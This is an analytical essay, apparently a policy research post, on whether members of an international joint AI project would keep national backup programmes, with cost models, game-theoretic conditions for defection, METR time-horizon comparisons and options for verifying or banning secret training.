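A full duplicate would be far more expensive. In September 2024 Belfield predicted that around 2028 a frontier training run would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, on computers that cost $10 billion to $100 billion to build. AI chips also lose their value fast, unlike fibre-optic cables, which lasted long enough to be useful after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

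Suppose that a country spends $40 billion on computers that stay competitive for four years. That is $10 billion a year before electricity and salaries, more than 20 times what Russia spent on GLONASS. If the chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent a year and the national model could replace half of the value of the project's, then access to the project would have to be worth more than

$10 billion / (0.05 × 0.5) = $400 billion a year

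for the programme to pay for itself as insurance. That is about a tenth of Britain's national income, 2 per cent of the EU's and just over 1 per cent of that of the United States. Advanced AI might one day be worth a tenth of national income, but a finance ministry would have to believe it before spending the money. For the EU as a whole, the sum is much easier to justify.

Money might not be enough to sustain a national programme. The United States controls the export of the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Belfield's plan would also give the joint project first access to these chips. A European or Canadian programme would therefore depend on chips that the United States, the likeliest controller of the joint project, could refuse to sell. The GLONASS satellites with Western electronics had the same weakness.

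The project's own model would also draw users and staff away from national programmes. A company that can use the best available model has less reason to pay for a weaker national one, and skilled engineers generally want to work at the frontier. But many customers will accept a slightly worse model if it is much cheaper. MacCarthy cites an estimate that open Chinese models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models.

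The value of a second-best model depends on the danger a government has in mind. If it wants hospitals, tax offices and software firms to keep working after a cutoff, a model a year behind the frontier might supply most of the value. If it fears that the project's AI will soon be able to improve itself, or will decide wars, a year's lag could be far too much. Governments with this fear most want a hedge, but they would also need the most expensive kind.

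### Open models as a cheap backup

Most countries can prepare for a cutoff much more cheaply by downloading a model that someone else has trained. Chinese firms publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them, and nobody can take them back. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes one of these, Kimi K3, as a match for the top American models when it came out in July 2026. Even if open models generally trail the best ones by some months, keeping one ready costs so little that a small risk of exclusion justifies it.

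Reiners thinks that European buyers may find such models irresistible for this reason, and MacCarthy doubts that the United States can persuade other countries to give them up when American ones "might vanish overnight". But a country that relies on these models needs China to keep publishing them. According to MacCarthy, China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, because it fears that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks.

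In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, but it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open releases. Foreign users could therefore keep models they had already downloaded but might not get later versions. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The controls would also let China retaliate against American restrictions on chips, which may be part of their purpose.

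### National programmes in 2026

Europe's largest public investment is in "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Each would cost about €4 billion, roughly the price of the data centre with 100,000 chips in the example above.

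The June cutoff cannot have prompted the gigafactories, because the Commission announced the first of them in February 2025. It presented them mainly as a way for European companies and researchers to catch up. But control over technology was already a concern. Reiners traces support for independence from the United States partly to the chip export controls of the Biden and Trump administrations. The cutoff probably made the programme easier to defend and expand. The programme is an incomplete hedge against the United States, because the centres will need many American-designed chips, which Washington has not promised to supply.

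Some governments would prefer to host the supplier. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). This would cost much less than training a rival model, but an American company with European offices must still obey American export law. Hosting would therefore help only if the company put its ownership, staff and models largely beyond that law, which the United States would surely resist. The EU and Canada are also looking to work together on alternatives to American AI, according to Reiners. That is the nearest thing so far to the allied project that MacAskill and Belfield describe, though it is still far from an "Airbus for AGI".

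China's programme is the clearest response to exclusion, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. But Belfield notes that China had already been trying for decades, without success, to build its own chip supply chain. The export controls made this industrial policy urgent and guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

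China has built the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, using only Chinese chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Such a record brings prestige but is weak evidence of how many AI chips a country can make. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei chips, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

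The duplicate has nevertheless affected American policy. Reiners writes that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on some Nvidia chips because it feared that tighter controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. China thus got better access to the shared supply by developing an inferior alternative, as Europe arguably did with GPS.

China is also recruiting partners. In July 2026, it and 28 other countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects and to support developing countries for five years. The organisation is more a bid for influence than a hedge, because its members have not agreed to build a frontier model together and most have little computing power to contribute.

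American AI companies, by contrast, built their models to make money and to compete with one another. The United States has no need to hedge against losing foreign models, but these companies still give it more national capacity than any other member could bring to a joint project or withdraw from one.

### Which members could hedge

The table sorts the likely members by what they could do if they lost access to a joint project. The judgements are rough and assume the project starts in the next few years.

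| Member | What it could train alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models | Chips and chipmaking machines from allies |
| China | Models close to the frontier | Too few advanced chips |
| EU countries together | Models some way behind | American chips; agreement among governments |
| Britain and Canada | Smaller or specialised models | Money and computing power |
| Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Smaller models | Cost; in Asia, reliance on American defence |

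The United States could keep a parallel programme with little effort. Even if it honoured a complete ban on training outside the project, its companies would still employ the engineers and own much of the equipment, and under MacAskill's plan half of the project's computers would be in the country. It could probably resume work within months of leaving. Its allies' best protection is their hold on the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a refusal to sell or service them would slow American progress, although, as with other embargoes on parts, the chips already in place would keep working.

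China has the strongest combination of motive and means to keep a national programme, but it might not be a member at all. Belfield thinks including it would create an unacceptable risk of theft. MacAskill would invite it to join, though not as a founder, and Brundage sees a serious possibility that both China and the United States would take part. Under MacAskill's plan, China and other late joiners would together hold at most 23 per cent of the votes, plus a small allocation given to every country in good standing. China accepted similarly limited terms in Galileo and kept building BeiDou throughout. There is little reason to expect it to behave differently with a more important technology and a less trusted partner.

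The middle powers have good reasons to hedge, but each could afford only part of a duplicate system. Most would probably keep a few data centres for ordinary use, a national laboratory, some military projects and a downloaded open model. These would protect many everyday services against a cutoff but would not let the countries compete with the project's best systems. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines can also threaten to withhold them from the United States, which needs them, but Japan and South Korea would risk losing American military protection by doing so.

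By pooling their money, the European members could get much closer to the frontier than any could alone. They would first have to agree on who would lead the work and where to put the computers. A similar dispute held up Galileo for months, and the AI chips they had bought could lose much of their value during such a delay.

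## Would parallel programmes weaken the project's restraint?

A member that runs its own programme alongside the joint project has less to lose by racing, attacking the project or leaving it. But the programme can also make these actions less tempting, because the member has less to fear from its partners. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how close the national programme is to the frontier and whether the other members can see it.

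### A joint laboratory that has to stay ahead

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider AI disarmament a nonstarter because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up nuclear warheads can spend the money on schools. But a model costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its best model to its rival, neither would be ahead and there would be no race.

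The United States and China could not trust each other to share their best work, because either could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to merge two of their best laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and to put their AI investment into the joint laboratory. As long as that laboratory is the best in the world, each country knows that it has the best AI. Each would get its own version of a common base model. They would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

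If the laboratory fell behind, this reassurance would disappear. Each government would suspect that the other had a better model and would have a reason to build one too. The design makes this hard to prevent, because knowledge can flow out of the laboratory without flowing back. If the joint model has an ability of J and a secret national team improves its copy by s, the national model has an ability of

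J + s,

which is more than J however good the joint laboratory is. Its size and talent help only if a useful improvement takes more chips and engineers than a national team can get. Improving an existing model is usually much cheaper than building one from nothing, so a government might need only a small secret programme to get ahead.

The members might not notice that their laboratory had fallen behind. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress has not sped up in general, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A government could keep its best model hidden for longer than a company can, because it doesn't need to sell the model.

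### What a six-month lag means

A national programme that everyone knows about, and that is well behind the joint one, is less likely to start a race. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a way to judge how far behind is far enough. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon of a programme six months behind is therefore smaller by a factor of

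2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2,

so it can handle tasks about a third as long. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's new tasks, which gives the following comparison:

| Lag | Share of the frontier horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 56% | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 31% | 8.5 hours |
| 7 months | 26% | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 2.7 hours |

A country six months behind the project would have a model that can do a day's work when the project's model can do more than three days'. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

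The shares in the table are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is 10 per cent shorter or longer than 3.6 months, the programme six months behind has between 28 and 35 per cent of the frontier horizon.

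However, equal ratios are not always equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of this distortion occurs below half an hour, so it should matter less for today's models if the pattern holds for longer tasks than Fithian studied.

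A bigger problem is that horizons describe tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For such work, the frontier model may have little advantage over an older one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation for September 2026 gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that horizons on real work grow more slowly. If so, a six-month lag would put a country less far behind than the table suggests.

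The same lag could also come to mean a larger gap in capability. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a model six months behind the frontier would handle tasks only a tenth as long as the frontier model could.

These percentages measure the length of tasks, not their value, so none of them is a replacement share. A model well behind the frontier could still keep everyday services running, so a government that worries only about those services can accept a lag that makes its programme unthreatening. A government worried about military inferiority can't accept that lag, because any programme strong enough to reassure it could also be used to race.

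### The temptation to attack

A national programme reduces what a member would lose by sabotaging the joint project, but it may also remove the member's motive for doing so.

Goldstein and Salib argue that a country losing an AI race has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the leader's military advantage becomes permanent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less sure that AI could ever give a country such an advantage, since the country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But they point out that a rival might attack anyway if it believed its survival was at stake. In a joint project, a member might fear that the host would seize the data centres and use the AI against its former partners.

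Let q be the chance that this happens, H the harm to the member if it does, and R the cost of retaliation for an attack. As before, V is the value of access and r the replacement share. An attack that reliably stopped the project would then be tempting if

q × H > (1 − r) × V + R.

In an invented case, q is 10 per cent, H is 1,200, V is 100 and R is 50. Without a national programme, an attack would prevent an expected harm of 120 but lose the member 150, so the member holds back. A programme that replaces half the value of access lowers the loss to 100. If H stays the same, the member now attacks. But the programme might also help the member defend itself, and if it reduces H to below 1,000, the member holds back again.

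A backup for hospitals and banks would reduce the damage from an attack but do little for defence, whereas a military programme could do both. But a military programme would also alarm the other members most. They might see it as preparation for a seizure of power and consider a preventive attack.

Secrecy makes this worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a world in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects that get too far ahead. They doubt that this arrangement would be stable unless each country could see what the others were doing. The same should be true inside a joint project. Members have little reason to attack a national programme that they can see is six months behind, but if they only suspect that one exists, they may assume it is dangerously advanced.

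### The temptation to leave

An invented example shows how a hedge affects the decision to leave. Suppose that access to the project is worth 100 to a member. By breaking the rules and leaving at a moment of its choice, it could gain 40, for instance from a head start with the project's latest methods. If its national programme can replace half of what it loses, leaving costs it 50. The gain is only 40, so it stays. If the programme can replace 70 per cent, leaving costs only 30 and the member goes. With D for the gain from defection, a member stays as long as

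(1 − r) × V > D,

which here means a replacement share below 60 per cent.

So far the hedge only weakens restraint, but the example assumes that a member that keeps the rules never loses access. Suppose instead that such a member faces a 30 per cent risk of exclusion without warning, and so without the head start. Suppose also that a state could stay out of the project from the beginning and run a full national programme worth 75 after costs.

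Without a hedge, joining is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the state stays out. A modest hedge with a replacement share of 30 per cent raises the value of joining to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79.

With the hedge, the state does better by joining, even if the hedge lowers its payoff by 2. Once inside, it has no reason to leave, because leaving would give it 40 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 79 from staying.

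A larger hedge would not work as well. If x is the risk of exclusion, the member stays only if

(1 − x) × V + x × r × V > D + r × V.

The table shows which replacement shares satisfy this condition and also make joining worth at least 75, leaving out the cost of the hedge.

| Risk of exclusion | Smallest share at which the state joins | Share above which it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
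| 10% | 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% | 43% |
| 40% | 38% | 33% |

When the risk of exclusion is 40 per cent, no hedge works, because the state needs a share of at least 38 per cent before it will join but would rather leave if it has more than 33 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on them. A higher risk of exclusion makes states want bigger hedges and also makes a hedge of any given size more dangerous to the project.

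The example also connects restraint with coercion. Suppose that there is no risk of arbitrary exclusion, but that the controller can demand concessions worth T in return for continued access. The member stays as long as

T ≤ (1 − r) × V − D.

Without a hedge, the controller can demand up to 60. With a replacement share of 30 per cent, it can demand only 30. The margin that the controller can exploit also keeps the member from leaving, so a hedge that protects the member from exploitation also reduces its reasons to stay. A project that never exploited its members would need the margin only for restraint, but members can't be sure in advance that they are joining one.

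### Bargains that need a credible rival

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, give another reason to tolerate national capacity. In their preliminary model of a technology race, a leader offers to share some of its discoveries if a laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The laggard can enforce the bargain because it can start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

Paying the laggard not to race works less well than sharing knowledge. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

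When small advances in AI are already valuable and the prize for winning is large, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal, though in some cases the gap must also not be too small. A joint project in which the weaker members had no capacity might therefore leave them unable to hold the strongest member to its promises.

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because many of the countries without them also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which may have mattered more to them than help with reactors.

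### A ban above a training threshold

The simplest remedy for parallel programmes is to ban them, as MacAskill proposes for frontier training outside the project. In the invented example, a completely effective ban would cut the replacement share to zero and raise the state's loss from leaving to 100. But with a 30 per cent risk of exclusion, the state would then refuse to join.

A ban also has to work against secret programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into three parts: controlling what happens at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors at a known site can cut the power if all else fails, and so few companies make advanced chips that a treaty organisation could track each chip from the factory. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for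 a dangerous model falls.

Many AI chips are already hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies that Epoch knows about, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. A secret programme with 100,000 chips would need only about one in every 200 of the world's frontier AI chips.

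The chips would also need a building and electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, 10²⁷ operations, a site below that limit would not be much of a danger. With the same assumptions about chip speed as before, training would take

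10²⁷ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. But if better methods made a model just as dangerous with 10²⁵ operations, the same site could train it in 29 days.

A government could also hide a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could work under the sea, but constant repairs would be extremely difficult. An ordinary industrial building would be easier, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that spreading the training over many small sites is another way to avoid detection.

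To keep a threshold meaningful, governments would therefore have to lower it over time or restrict research into more efficient training. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an agreement that would restrict this research and also gather even small clusters of chips into monitored centres if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. Monitoring researchers is more intrusive than monitoring chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

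The United States would have the least trouble stopping programmes on its own territory. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that no company could train a frontier model elsewhere. The law may not allow this in practice. Even if it did, the other members would depend on the American government to restrain American companies, and that government could later lift the restrictions.

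### Declared and inspected programmes

The project could instead let members keep national programmes if they declare them, stay below agreed limits and admit inspectors. Members would then have some protection against exclusion without needing to hide their programmes.

A member with working data centres could quickly break its promise, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the other side could respond just as quickly because it would have kept its capacity too. The risk depends on how much of a lead the first country gets by cheating.

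METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a rough estimate of the lead a cheat could gain. If inspectors discovered the violation after a month and the others immediately resumed training, the cheat's horizon would be 2^(1 / 3.6), or about 1.2, times as long as theirs. If the others had dismantled their data centres, they would first have to rebuild them. Finke gives four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The factor would be 2.2 with that construction time and 10 with a construction time of 12 months. The calculation probably overstates the lead, because it assumes that the cheat can start at once and keep up the normal pace of progress alone. It still suggests that a successful secret programme could gain a larger lead under a ban followed by slow rebuilding than under a system of open programmes.

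Inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match. Some false declarations would be easy to spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

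Sharing what the inspectors found would be harder. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. International inspectors could work the same way, but Beijing or Washington would have to accept a verdict without seeing the reasons for it. Anthropic had also invited METR in, and a government with something to hide would cooperate less.

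### Consultation and notice

A duty to consult before starting a national programme would be easier to negotiate than a ban, but the one in Article XIV(d) of the Intelsat agreement did little to stop members from building their own satellites. A similar duty would probably do even less for AI. Intelsat's assembly had six months to give its findings. The frontier horizon would triple in that time, so members could be discussing a programme that was already out of date.

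The other members would still learn through consultation that the programme existed, which might prevent some of the fear that secrecy causes. A notice period for leaving also gives members warning. For an agreement to limit AI training, Finke recommends four months, based on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 treaties. Finke thinks governments will insist on some right to withdraw, because their views of AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to cheat without one.

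In a joint project, the notice period would also create a problem that Finke's agreement does not have. A departing member could copy as much as possible if it kept its access for the four months, but it would have a reason to leave without notice if it lost access as soon as it gave notice. The project could reduce this problem by continuing to supply the existing model but withholding new ones.

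### Binding limits on exclusion

The project could also reduce members' need for a hedge by making arbitrary exclusion less likely. In the invented example, cutting that risk from 30 to 10 per cent makes joining worth 90 even without a national programme. A member would then leave only if the replacement share exceeded 56 per cent, rather than 43, so the project could tolerate larger hedges. In the economic model of self-binding, the controller has a similar reason to limit its own demands.

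The limits must not protect members who break the rules. If the project could never expel a member, they could do so without penalty. Someone other than the controller would therefore have to decide whether a member had broken the rules, and the controller would have to obey the decision.

That is a lot to ask of a government that hosts the most powerful technology in the world. Patell and Guest examine a related promise by the United States not to use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. They give two reasons to doubt it. A penalty that deters a country today may do little to deter it once AI has made it much richer and stronger, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

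One of their suggestions is for the country to hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its word. A host could make a similar deposit to guarantee access. But if the deposit was worth half as much as the project and the project's value then grew tenfold, the deposit would cover only a twentieth of it. Physical control might be a more lasting guarantee, because if each country ran its version of Goldstein and Salib's joint model on its own soil, the other could not take it away. At the present rate of progress, though, a country that got no later models would fall far behind within a year.

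### Inspection without a joint project

If inspectors can reliably stop members from racing in secret, governments might not need a joint project. They could agree on limits, inspect one another and keep their own laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty of this kind. It would ban training above one threshold and require countries to report smaller runs in advance and get approval for them. The United States and China would both receive information about declared runs so that each could check it. The draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons while keeping separate weapons laboratories.

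This objection is largely right about racing. A joint laboratory alone does not prevent secret national models, and a project with inspectors good enough to find them would not need the laboratory. A treaty would also avoid giving one host the power to exclude everyone else, which makes members want hedges.

Goldstein and Salib would reply that such limits sacrifice too much of what AI can do for medicine and the economy. Barnett and Scher, who favour an eventual halt to frontier development, accept that it would delay these benefits. A limit on training alone would sacrifice fewer of them. Finke points out that models would keep improving through better data and methods, although this would also make the limit less effective.

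A joint project also gives states something to lose, because it can cut off a country that cheats. The draft treaty offers them safety from one another's AI, but a country gets that safety as long as the others obey the rules, even if it doesn't. The United States and China can build advanced models alone, so they might not value access enough to change their behaviour, and inspection would probably be the main restraint on them. For Britain, Canada or Japan, access might be the main reason to join, and those are also the countries least able to race if they left.
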